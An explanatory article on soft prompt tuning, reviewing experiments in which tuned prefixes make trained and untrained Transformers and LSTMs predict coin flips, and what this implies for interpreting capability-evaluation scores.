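# Soft prompt tuning of untrained and partly trained networks, and what it implies for capability evaluation

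## Sequence prediction, frozen networks and tuned prefixes

Soft prompt tuning adapts a neural network to a task without changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. An experimenter places a few vectors of real numbers (a soft prefix, or soft prompt) before the network's input and adjusts only those vectors to improve the output. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tried this on a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) whose weights were still at their random starting values. With six tuned vectors, the network predicted coin flips nearly as well as the best possible predictor.

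People normally use soft prompts on networks that have already been trained extensively, and they naturally take a good result as a sign of something the network learned in training. Training can't explain the result for random weights. The weights may have contained a usable mechanism anyway, or the tuning may have supplied the ability. The difference matters to anyone who tunes a model to find out what it can do.

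### Log loss and regret

A sequence predictor takes in tokens, the basic symbols of its input, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and heads and tails in a sequence of coin flips. Log loss scores the predictions by adding up, over the sequence, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to each token that actually came next.

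log loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Log loss is zero when the predictor gives the correct token probability 1, and becomes large as that probability approaches 0. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. A predictor that always gives heads probability 1/2 gives the sequence heads, heads, tails probability 1/8, so its total loss is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

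Some log loss is unavoidable. On a fair coin, for example, no predictor can average less than ln 2 per flip. Regret measures only the avoidable part. It is a predictor's expected log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true source of the data, which for a coin means knowing its bias (the probability of heads). Genewein and colleagues plot regret as a running total, so the curve rises while the predictor does worse than one that knows the bias and flattens once it does equally well.

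A predictor that is not given the bias must incur some regret while the evidence comes in. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest average loss when the source is hidden but drawn from a known distribution. It keeps a weight for every possible source, multiplies each weight by the probability that source assigned to the latest observation, and averages the sources' predictions using the updated weights. Even this predictor has some regret, so "optimal" in the coin-flip experiments means matching this procedure, not zero regret.

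### Two coin problems and their best predictors

Suppose first that the bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The recipe then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) after k heads in n flips. This is the frequency of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed flips.

Now suppose there are only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and a fair draw decides which of them produces the whole sequence. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. All that matters is therefore d, the number of heads minus the number of tails:

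probability of heads = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4ᵈ / (1 + 4ᵈ)

After a single head the odds are four to one, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Flips so far | Laplace's rule | Two-coin predictor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 head | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 3 heads | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| 10 heads | 0.917 | 0.800 |
| 6 heads and 4 tails | 0.583 | 0.765 |

The two rules give nearly the same prediction after one flip and then diverge. After ten heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/12, which would keep rising towards 1 with more heads, while the two-coin predictor stays just below 0.8 because no coin in the mixture has a higher bias. After six heads and four tails, the two-coin predictor puts nearly all its weight on the 0.8 coin, while Laplace's rule stays near the observed frequency. To do well on both problems, a network given a different prefix for each would have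 to make quite different predictions from the same flips.

If all biases are equally likely, a coin's flips have an average entropy (unavoidable log loss) of exactly half a nat each. A predictor that always assigns probability one half has a log loss of ln 2 per flip, so its regret, the loss above that entropy, is 50 × (ln 2 − 1/2), or 9.66 nats, over 50 flips. Laplace's rule gives a particular sequence of n flips with k heads the probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and its regret over 50 flips, averaged over biases and sequences, is 1.57 nats. Most of that regret comes from the early flips, and the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips. Over 200 flips, Laplace's rule has a regret of about 2.2 nats, compared with 38.6 for the constant prediction.

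On the two-coin mixture, the constant guess does about as badly, losing 9.6 nats over 50 flips. The optimal predictor loses at most ln 2 (0.69) nats, because it always gives a sequence at least half the probability that the true coin does. Laplace's rule, which is optimal when the coin's bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, loses about 1.5 nats here. Most of the possible improvement over the constant guess therefore comes from counting heads, and a smaller part comes from knowing the two possible biases.

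Networks can learn such rules through training. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes the usual loop: draw a source at random, sample a sequence from it, adjust the weights to lower the log loss, and repeat with a new source. With enough capacity and training, the network comes to behave like the Bayes-optimal predictor for that distribution of sources. It then adapts to each new coin from the flips alone, without further weight changes, which is a form of in-context learning.

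### What a Transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, originally for machine translation. The variant that predicts the next token starts with an embedding, which maps each token to a vector. In Genewein and colleagues' coin-flip network, the embedding maps each head or tail to a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks its position in the sequence.

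Attention then combines information across positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output at a position is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once,

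Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. A causal mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight, so that no prediction can draw on the token it is supposed to predict.

A layer usually contains several sets of these matrices side by side, each called an attention head, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The coin-flip network has one such layer, and large language models stack many. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score per possible token, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

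An untrained Transformer still averages over the past, though with arbitrary weights and values, and averaging is a large part of what a coin predictor needs. For example, if an attention head puts equal weight on all positions and has the value 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its output after n flips with k heads is k/n. Adding two positions at the front, one with the value 1 and one with the value 0, changes the output to (k+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. The later parts of the network would still have to turn this average into the right scores, and real tuned vectors may well do something messier, but the example helps explain how a few vectors at the front could matter so much.

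A prefix enters the average the same way these two imaginary positions do. Its vectors have keys and values, so they take a share of the attention weight and add their values to the output. In a network with a single attention layer, that is the prefix's only effect on the average. The queries and keys of the flips do not depend on the numbers in the prefix, so changing those numbers leaves the ratio between the weights on any two flips the same. With more layers the prefix can do more, because the altered output of one layer becomes the input of the next.

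Genewein and colleagues also tested an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state with each one. A prefix can affect an LSTM's later predictions only through the network's state when the real data begin.

### Tuning a soft prefix

Soft prompt tuning in its present form goes back to Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. The procedure, which Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, lay out for a general reader, goes like this:

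1. Freeze every weight of the network.
2. Create a fixed number of vectors, each as long as a token embedding. They can start as random numbers or as copies of the embeddings of real tokens.
3. Embed the input as usual and join the new vectors to the front of it.
4. Run the network on the combined sequence and compute the log loss on the tokens it should predict.
5. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the network to find how a small change in each number would change the loss.
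6. Move the numbers in the prefix a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leave everything else alone, and go back to step 3 with fresh examples.

The loss is computed on the data but not on the prefix. In the coin-flip case, the data are sequences sampled from the target distribution, and tuning minimises the summed log loss of each sequence given the prefix, averaged over many sequences. The error signal has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the prefix, so tuning requires access to the weights, even though they never change, and can't be done by a user who can only type text into the model.

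A prefix of p vectors, each of length e, has p × e adjustable numbers, so six vectors of length 128 have 768. A five-vector prompt for T5 XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, has only 20,480. Lester and Constant point out that a text prompt typically has room for fewer than 50 examples, whereas tuning can condense thousands or millions of them into the soft prompt. This is useful in practice, but it makes tuned scores hard to interpret because the prefix adds information about the task that the network may never have had.

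Among trained models, soft prompt tuning works best on the largest. Lester and colleagues tested T5 models of five sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-understanding tasks, and found that tuning prompts did worse than tuning all the weights on the smaller models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. Lester and Constant suggest that a larger trained model needs less of a "push" to perform a specific task, which would mean the ability is already in the model.

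A side result from the same paper also shows that what the weights had already learned mattered. T5 was originally trained to fill in masked stretches of text, with special marker tokens in every answer. On many tasks, the mid-sized models with only this training never learned to output a permitted answer label under a tuned prompt, so they scored zero. Up to 100,000 more steps of training on ordinary text continuation, a tenth as many as in the original training, improved results at every size, though only modestly for the largest model. The zeros are weak evidence about how much English the models understood, because a model that cannot produce a valid label scores zero whatever else it can do.

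### Hard prompts, prefix-tuning and weight tuning

A hard prompt consists of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Its vectors come from the frozen embedding, so one can choose only the tokens and their order, and gradient descent cannot take a small step from one token to another. Coin flips need only two tokens, so there are 64 possible six-token prompts, and Genewein and colleagues tried them all. A soft prefix of the same length can use vectors in the 128-dimensional embedding space that correspond to neither heads nor tails.

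*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) tunes vectors at every layer of the network, not just at the input. Lester and colleagues developed their method at the same time and present it as a simplification of this one. Prefix tuning gives more control because it directly sets the activations (internal values) at the prefix positions in every layer, whereas with a soft prompt the network computes them from the tuned input. Li and Liang argue that tuned input vectors can express strictly more than real words can, and that vectors at every layer can express still more.

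Genewein and colleagues use "prefix-tuning" for every method that optimises something placed before the input, including hard tokens, and call Lester and colleagues' method "Soft Prompting". Genewein and colleagues' result for the untrained Transformer involves only vectors at the input, so it does not depend on the extra freedom of Li and Liang's method.

Weight tuning changes the network itself. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and cheaper versions adjust only some of them, such as the embedding or the unembedding. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which keeps an existing weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction to it:

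h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Only A and B change during tuning, and B starts at zero so that tuning begins from the unmodified network. Genewein and colleagues chose a rank of 4, which gives a 128 by 128 matrix 1,024 trainable numbers instead of 16,384. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

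Adding BA to W₀ after tuning gives an ordinary network with slightly different weights. This network can compute new queries and keys, so it can shift attention from one flip to another, which a prefix cannot do in a single layer. Hu and colleagues also note that raising the rank brings LoRA closer to full fine-tuning, while lengthening a prefix uses up space in the input. They found prefix-tuning difficult to optimise, and its performance did not rise steadily with the number of trainable values. When a soft prefix fails, the cause may therefore be poor optimisation as much as a limitation of the frozen weights.

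When a network's weights are frozen, any computation it performs with a tuned prefix is one it could already perform on some input. But the network might never encounter that input otherwise, and finding it may take as much learning as changing the weights would. The untrained Transformer is also hard to reconcile with the view that weight tuning teaches a network new things while prefix tuning only brings out old ones, since it has no earlier training for the prefix to bring out.

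### Default behaviour, elicitation and capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, often with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such evaluations are almost ubiquitous and a key pillar of AI risk management, though their rigour varies greatly. The simplest kind measures a model's default behaviour by recording its output on ordinary input, with no tuning. Elicitation is any procedure that aims to bring out a model's best performance on a task, and elicited performance is the score after it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, command-line access, and picking the best of several answers. It puts the possible gains as roughly equal to those from a five- to twentyfold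 increase in training compute.

Definitions of elicitation differ on whether the ability must already be in the model, which matters for soft prompts. The AI Security Institute's definition concerns latent abilities, so it presupposes that the model already has them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead uses the score that is likely within reach after as much enhancement, including fine-tuning, as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Under that definition, an ability counts if the actor could get it, whether it was in the weights or came from the tuning. The difficulty is then deciding how much effort is enough, because there is always some way to improve the score. The DeepMind paper treats the right stopping point as an open question.

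A score means little unless the procedure behind it is reported. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about one test configuration. They found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles they audited on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. For a tuned prefix, the relevant details include the number of vectors, the amount of tuning data and the number of steps. A random-network control adds a baseline by applying the same tuning to an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much of the score appears without training the network itself.

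## Coin-flip predictors: tuned prefixes on trained and untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (NeurIPS 2025) tuned prefixes on networks they had trained on coin flips, and then on networks with random weights. They chose coin flips because the best predictor has a known formula, so they could measure how far a tuned network falls short of the best possible score. Nobody can do this for a language model. The trained networks behave much as Bayesian theory predicts. The random Transformer is harder to explain because the theory concerns what a network has learned from data.

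### The networks, the targets and the tuning methods

The Transformer has one attention layer with four heads and a width of 128, followed by a feed-forward layer four times as wide, for a total of roughly 200,000 weights. The LSTM has one hidden layer of the same width. Every sequence starts with a vector of zeros, so that the network has an input before it predicts the first flip. Any prefix comes right after this vector.

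For pretraining, Genewein and colleagues drew a new coin for each sequence, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. They trained for 1,000 gradient steps, each on 256 sequences of 100 flips. They then adapted the pretrained networks to either a single coin with bias 0.2 or the two-coin mixture with biases 0.2 and 0.8. They adapted the untrained networks to either the same two-coin mixture or the coins with uniformly random bias used in pretraining.

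Tuning also took 1,000 steps with 256 sequences each, but the sequences were only 50 flips long. The test used 2,048 sequences of 200 flips, so it also measured how well each solution worked on sequences longer than those used in tuning. The team ran every method ten times and reported the median. All of this took under six hours on one graphics processor.

Four of the methods tune a prefix, which has six positions in the main experiments:

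- A hard prefix is one of the 64 sequences of six actual flips.
- A simplex prefix allows blends, such as 30% heads and 70% tails, at each position.
- A real prefix allows any two real numbers at each position, one in the slot for heads and one in the slot for tails.
- A soft prefix skips the embedding and sets all 128 numbers at each position directly, 768 in total.

The embedding is a linear map from two numbers to 128, so hard, simplex and real prefixes are confined to a two-dimensional plane of the 128-dimensional space, while a soft prefix can use any point in the space.

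The other five methods change the weights of the embedding, the unembedding, both of these, the whole network, or, through LoRA, the attention layer. LoRA was available only for the Transformer and, at rank 4 on four matrices, has 4,096 trainable parameters, over five times as many as the soft prefix. For comparison, the team computed the exact Bayesian predictors and tested networks with no tuning and with random flips as a prefix.

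### Prompting as conditioning

After pretraining on uniformly random coins, a good network should predict approximately like Laplace's rule. It gets no signal that the first six flips are a prompt, and treats them as evidence about the coin. If the prompt contains h heads in L flips, and k of the next n flips are heads, the ideal pretrained predictor gives

probability of heads = (h + k + 1) / (L + n + 2)

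In probability theory, this is called conditioning. The prompt shifts the predictor's distribution over possible coins, and later flips shift it further by the same rule. In this account, a good prompt is good evidence for the target, and the predictor learns to use evidence during pretraining.

If the target is a single source that had positive weight in pretraining, a long enough hard prompt will always work. Adding typical flips from the 0.2 coin concentrates the distribution around 0.2 until the predictions are as good as one likes. Genewein and colleagues use this as their positive case, though the prompt may need to be much longer than six flips.

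Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, applied the same account to prompt search. They had a trained predictor of this type generate 5,000 long sequences from an empty context, and treated the token frequencies in each as a sample from the network's prior, its distribution over sources before any evidence. They then used these samples to search, without running the network, for hard prompts that would make it generate sequences with chosen properties. On the coin-type predictor, a standard search that uses the network's gradients matched or beat their method. Still, their method could not have worked if the trained network's behaviour were far from Bayesian. An untrained network has no such prior, because no training distribution has shaped its predictions.

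### A single coin: hard and soft prefixes of equal length

The best predictor for a single coin with a bias of 0.2 always gives heads a probability of 0.2. It has nothing to learn from the flips, so its regret is zero. Of the 64 hard prompts, those with one head and five tails bring the ideal pretrained predictor closest to this:

| Flips after the prompt | No prompt | One head and five tails | Target |
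|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 2 heads | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2 heads and 8 tails | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| 4 heads and 6 tails | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

The prompt corrects most of the initial error, but the predictor still reacts to flips it should ignore. Its expected regret over 50 flips falls from 1.48 nats to 0.57. Even the best prompt of 25 flips would leave about 0.2 nats, because 25 flips can't establish a coin's bias with certainty.

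Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt of six vectors reached the optimum in both the trained Transformer and the trained LSTM, and that no other prefix method did. Its performance worsened only slightly between flip 50 and flip 200, which is twice the length of the pretraining sequences. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well.

The team projected the networks' internal activations onto the two directions in which they varied most to see what the prefixes were doing. For ordinary flips, one direction tracked the number of flips so far and the other tracked the ratio of heads to tails. Soft prefixes moved the activations outside the range that ordinary sequences reach, most visibly in the Transformer, yet the networks still responded to later flips in an orderly way. One plausible interpretation is that a soft prefix makes the network nearly certain of the coin's bias,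 a level of certainty that otherwise only a very long run of real flips would justify.

The comparison shows that testing a network with only the best hard prompt can badly underestimate what it can do with a tuned prefix of the same length. In this experiment, the trained network already predicts coins of every bias, including 0.2, and the prefix selects one of them, so few would object to calling this elicitation.

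Soft prefixes may outperform real ones here because the embedding has more dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Genewein and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that frontier models usually have far more tokens than embedding dimensions. Arbitrary mixtures of that many token embeddings could normally produce any soft vector. A third-party summary of their paper reports that cutting the embedding width from 128 to 4 removed most of the advantage, and that a wider, two-layer network gave similar results overall.

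### Why a prefix fails on the two-coin mixture

To match the best predictor on the two-coin mixture, the pretrained predictor would have to start with half its weight on 0.2, half on 0.8 and nothing in between. No sequence of flips can put it in that state. After h heads and t tails, a uniform prior becomes a distribution over the bias θ with density proportional to

θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ

The logarithm of this expression, h ln θ + t ln(1 − θ), is concave (it curves downward everywhere), so the density can have only one peak, at the observed frequency of heads. A longer prompt narrows the peak, because the variance shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of flips. Flips that favor the 0.2 coin count against the 0.8 coin, and an even mix of heads and tails favors a fair coin, which isn't in the mixture.

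Any six-flip prompt increases the ideal pretrained predictor's expected regret. Even the least harmful one, three heads and three tails, raises it from 1.48 to 1.96 nats over 50 flips, while the two-coin optimum is 0.69 nats.

No prefix method reached the optimum on the mixture with either network, though soft prompting was again the best of them and improved on the untuned network. Full weight tuning reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the Transformer and two of the embedding variants on the LSTM. These solutions stayed optimal even beyond flip 50. Weight tuning can replace the uniform prior with a different one, but it permanently alters the network and, without a saved copy of the old weights, loses performance on the original coins.

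Genewein and colleagues repeated the soft methods with 25 prefix positions to test whether a longer prefix would help. Performance improved slightly in some cases but never reached the optimum.

The proof about single peaks covers only prompts made of actual coin flips. A soft vector is not a possible observation, so Bayes' rule does not predict its effect, and the failure of soft prompting on the mixture is an experimental finding. Genewein and colleagues say soft prefixes could in principle reprogram a trained network for arbitrary targets, but report that this did not happen. The result covers two small networks, two prefix lengths and one optimisation procedure, so gradient descent may have missed a better prefix.

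### How general the two limits are

Genewein and colleagues state two general limits on prompting. The first is that a prompt that selects one source well usually cannot keep the predictor uncertain among several, as the mixture illustrates. The second concerns substantially new targets, which require behaviour unlike that of any source in pretraining. A coin with a bias absent from pretraining is not new in this sense, because pretraining included similar biases, but a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is. The pretrained predictor's output depends only on the number of heads and tails, so it keeps giving each side a probability of about one half however long the pattern runs, and no hard prompt can make it predict the alternation.

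The coin experiments do not test this limit, since both targets consist of coins with ordinary biases. Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion about trained models and tasks that need new attention patterns. They also concede that "substantially new" is hard to define for a frontier model, because nobody can write down its pretraining distribution.

The limit on mixtures does not hold for every prior. Suppose a predictor has learned that the coin has a bias of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Any prompt with as many heads as tails leaves both biases equally likely, so the predictor can stay in a two-peaked state however long the prompt is. A prior with a gap in the middle behaves similarly.

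An unusual prompt can make a predictor less certain about which source it is seeing. Suppose a coin has a 99% chance of being fair and a 1% chance of always landing tails. After seven tails in a row, the probability of the trick coin is about 56%, so the predictor is far less sure which coin it has than it was at the start. Typical prompts instead narrow the range of sources.

The limit disappears if the family of sources is rich enough. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor, which they call artificial, that reads its prompt as a program for computing a prior, so the right prompt can give it any computable mixture of coins. A prompt can also make Solomonoff's universal predictor, an idealised and uncomputable mixture over all computable sources, approximate any computable target. That prompt may have to be very long, and whether short ones suffice is an open problem. The inability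 of a prompt to produce the two-coin predictor is therefore a result about pretraining on uniformly random coins, and doesn't necessarily apply to a model with broader training.

### The same tuning on random weights

Genewein and colleagues next tuned prefixes for untrained networks, with weights still at their random starting values. Hard, simplex and real prefixes did not help the Transformer much, but a soft prefix of the same length, six positions, brought it close to the optimum on both targets. For coins with uniformly random bias, the optimum is Laplace's rule, which pretraining had produced by adjusting every weight. A soft prefix had little effect on the untrained LSTM.

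| Network | Target | Tuned soft prefix | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Transformer | single coin | optimal | most methods very good |
| Trained LSTM | single coin | optimal | most methods very good |
| Trained Transformer | two-coin mixture | improved, not optimal | full tuning and LoRA optimal |
| Trained LSTM | two-coin mixture | improved, not optimal | full tuning and two embedding variants optimal |
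| Untrained Transformer | mixture or random coins | close to optimal up to flip 50 | LoRA very effective |
| Untrained LSTM | mixture or random coins | very little effect | much better than the prefix |

The untrained Transformer's good performance deteriorated quickly after flip 50, where the tuning sequences ended, whereas the trained Transformer with a soft prefix for the single coin lost little up to flip 200. The trained network has a general procedure for updating on flips, so the prefix only has to set its starting point. In the untrained network, the prefix has to help produce the updating, and tuning measured performance only over the first 50 flips. A longer prefix of 25 positions did not help much.

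Among the weight-tuning methods, LoRA worked very well on the untrained Transformer and beat the soft prefix. Zhong and Andreas tuned the embedding and unembedding of random Transformers on algorithmic tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the same ranking on those tasks, with LoRA doing better than Zhong and Andreas's method and soft prompting doing slightly worse.

Both the trained and the untrained Transformer miss the optimum on the two-coin mixture, for different reasons. Before any tuning, a pretrained network that matched Laplace's rule would be about 0.8 nats from the optimum at flip 50, and its soft prefix removes only part of that gap. An untrained network starts much further away. If it always predicted one half, it would be nearly 9 nats from the optimum. Genewein and colleagues plot the remaining gaps but do not rank the two networks. The argument about single-peaked posteriors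 cannot explain the untrained network's gap, because that network never acquired a uniform prior over coins. Its random weights may limit it, or the optimiser may have missed a better prefix.

On this target, a curve that comes fairly close to the optimum does not show that the network has learned the specific biases 0.2 and 0.8. A network that only counted heads and applied Laplace's rule would cover 91% of the distance between the constant guess and the two-coin optimum. Looking at the network's predictions after, say, six heads and four tails would be a direct test, because Laplace's rule and the optimal rule differ widely there.

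Genewein and colleagues conclude that "relatively complex in-context algorithms are easily available in the untrained net". Some input makes the network behave this way, but this doesn't establish how much of the behaviour came from the search for that input.

### A possible mechanism: prefix vectors as imaginary flips

Genewein and colleagues do not explain how six vectors turn random weights into a coin predictor. The following illustration, which is not from their paper, uses a simplified attention head to show one way it could happen.

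Suppose the head gives every flip the same attention weight. Call its value for heads v₁ and its value for tails v₀. Suppose also that the prefix vectors together get as much weight as w flips and have an average value of s. After n flips with k heads, the output of the head is

(w·s + k·v₁ + (n − k)·v₀) / (w + n)

The prefix works like w imaginary flips, or pseudo-counts, added to the real ones. If s lies a fraction σ of the way from v₀ to v₁, the output lies a fraction

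(k + wσ) / (n + w)

of the way along the same line. The earlier example with two imaginary positions is the case w = 2 and σ = 1/2. Other choices give other predictors:

| Prefix weight w | Position σ | Fraction | Equivalent predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | (k + 1)/(n + 2) | Laplace's rule |
| 8 | 1/4 | (k + 2)/(n + 8) | Laplace's rule after one head and five tails |
| very large | 1/5 | about 0.2 | the single 0.2 coin |

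In this simplified head, six hard tokens can count as only six flips, but a single soft vector can count as many because attention exponentiates its scores. A prefix vector that scores 3 higher than a flip gets e³, or about 20, times the weight, so five such vectors count as about 100 flips.

A heavy prefix is also useful for the two-coin mixture. The best predictor there depends on d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, and the plain frequency of heads does not determine d. Six heads in ten flips and 60 heads in 100 have the same frequency, but d is 2 in one case and 20 in the other. With w = 100 and σ = 1/2, the fraction becomes

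1/2 + d / (2(n + 100))

For short sequences the denominator changes slowly, so the output moves roughly in proportion to d. Later the approximation gets worse, because the same d has half as much effect after 200 flips as after 50. A solution of this kind would work over the tuning length and deteriorate beyond it, as the soft-prompted Transformer did. The position vectors could also explain the deterioration, since tuning never included the later positions.

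The network must still convert the average into a probability, and the random layers after the attention head do not do this correctly by default. They might well give tails a higher probability when more of the flips are heads. The 128 dimensions could help correct this. The part of s that lies off the line between v₀ and v₁ shifts the input of the feed-forward layer in a direction that no flip can produce. Because that layer is nonlinear, the shift can switch some of its units on and others off, which changes the strength and direction of the final scores' response to heads. Hard, simplex and real prefixes can produce such shifts only with inputs from a plane.

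The scores in actual random heads vary, so some flips count more than others, and the network has four heads with different values. Gradient descent may use this variation in ways that have little to do with counting. But the simplified head shows that a prefix can succeed even if the random weights contain nothing like a learned coin predictor, because the averaging comes from the Transformer's architecture. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, by Hsu and Lai (2026), supports the general possibility by proving that suitable prompts make a random attention layer approximate a broad class of functions.

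### Why the untrained LSTM barely responds

An LSTM updates its internal state at each step as follows:

new state = f × old state + i × new content

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output, separately for each of the 128 units. To count heads over a long sequence, a unit must keep f close to 1. Small random weights without a bias put the gates near one half, so the state halves with each flip. After ten flips, only about a thousandth of the prefix's direct contribution is left. In the simplified attention head, a prefix with the weight of two flips still has a sixth of the total weight after ten flips.

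A random LSTM of this kind forgets the data in the same way, so it mostly reflects the last few flips, but it needs a count of all of them. A prefix that comes before the data has no lasting effect on the gates. Training can move the gates to useful values, which would explain why the trained LSTM responded to soft prefixes much as the trained Transformer did.

This explanation again simplifies, and optimisation may be part of the problem. The soft-prompted LSTM's tuning loss fell very slowly on the two-coin mixture. Genewein and colleagues say the tuning may not have converged, though they doubt that more steps would change the result.

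Random recurrent networks can still be useful despite this result. Reservoir computing, which Hsu and Lai compare with their own approach, feeds data through a fixed random recurrent network and trains only a simple output layer to read its state. In the coin experiments, weight tuning also did much better than a prefix on the untrained LSTM. A soft prompt may therefore fail only because the prefix was the wrong place to intervene.

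### How much of the result the tuning supplied

"Untrained" describes the weights of the network, but the network and its prefix together went through a good deal of training:

| | Pretraining the network | Tuning the soft prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers adjusted | roughly 200,000 | 768 |
| Gradient steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Flips | 25.6 million | 12.8 million |

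Tuning the prefix used as many steps and sequences as training the weights of the pretrained networks. Choosing one of 64 hard prompts conveys at most six bits of information, so if a hard prompt had made the random Transformer predict well, it would have been natural to say that the network already had the ability. But tuning fits 768 real numbers to 256,000 examples, so it could have supplied a great deal of information itself.

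A prefix can store information about its training data. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, found that tuned prompts let randomly initialised Transformers memorise finite datasets, and that the initialisation method affected the results. Memorised sequences cannot explain the coin results, because the test used new flips and there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 flips. The prefix must have helped to produce a rule that works on new data, but it could still have stored the details specific to the target. For the mixture, those are little more than two biases and their equal weights.

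The LSTM is the best evidence that the prefix alone does not explain the Transformer's result. It hardly improved with a soft prefix of the same size, tuned with the same number of steps and examples. Something in the Transformer must therefore contribute, and the averaging built into attention is a good candidate. That contribution needed no training, so the score of a soft-prompted network can combine at least three things: what the architecture computes with any weights, what the weights have learned, and what the tuning added. The untrained Transformer's score is nearly optimal even though its weights have learned nothing.

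It is less clear how far this holds across random Transformers. The ten repetitions used different data and different starting prefixes, but Genewein and colleagues do not list the network's random weights among the things they varied, so the consistent results may all come from one random network. They also leave open whether a tuned prefix transfers from one model to another. Testing a prefix on a network with fresh random weights would show whether it relies on the architecture or on the particular weights it was tuned on.

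On the same flips, the trained Transformer with the single coin and the untrained Transformer with random coins can reach similarly low regret above their respective optima. Low regret therefore doesn't show whether a prefix selects a learned predictor or helps build one out of random parts. Behaviour after flip 50 distinguishes the two cases here, as does the random-network control. The same ambiguity arises with language, because when a tuned prompt recovers facts from a model, tuning may have put some of those facts into the prompt.

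## Random transformers with learned embeddings: arithmetic, recall and text

A soft prefix does not change how the data are encoded. In the coin-flip experiments, heads and tails kept their random embeddings, and a random unembedding turned the final vector into probabilities. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) instead trained the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding, and left the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values.

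Learning the embeddings gives much more control than a prefix, because new embeddings can change which tokens attend to each other even in a single layer. It also involves more trainable parameters, with 104,448 for adding ten-digit numbers compared with 768 in the coin-flip prefix. Even so, the frozen layers hold over 99% of the network's 25 million weights.

### Four algorithmic tasks

The main networks had two layers and a width of 1,024. Zhong and Andreas tested them on four tasks:

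- Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199, so 150 and 100 give 51.
- In the recall task, called needle-in-a-haystack, the input lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then repeats one marker. For a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the answer is 2.
- Decimal addition uses two ten-digit numbers with their digits reversed. In a shorter example, 39 + 71 = 110 becomes 9 3 1 7, with the answer 0 1 1.
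- In parenthesis balancing, the network must decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. For example, (())() is balanced and)( is not.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
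| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

"Random" here describes a transformer with learned embeddings and frozen random layers. Each figure is the median of ten runs with different random weights, so the result does not depend on one favorable set of weights. The coin-flip experiments did not rule out that possibility. The tests used new examples, and for modular addition Zhong and Andreas held back 5% of all possible pairs.

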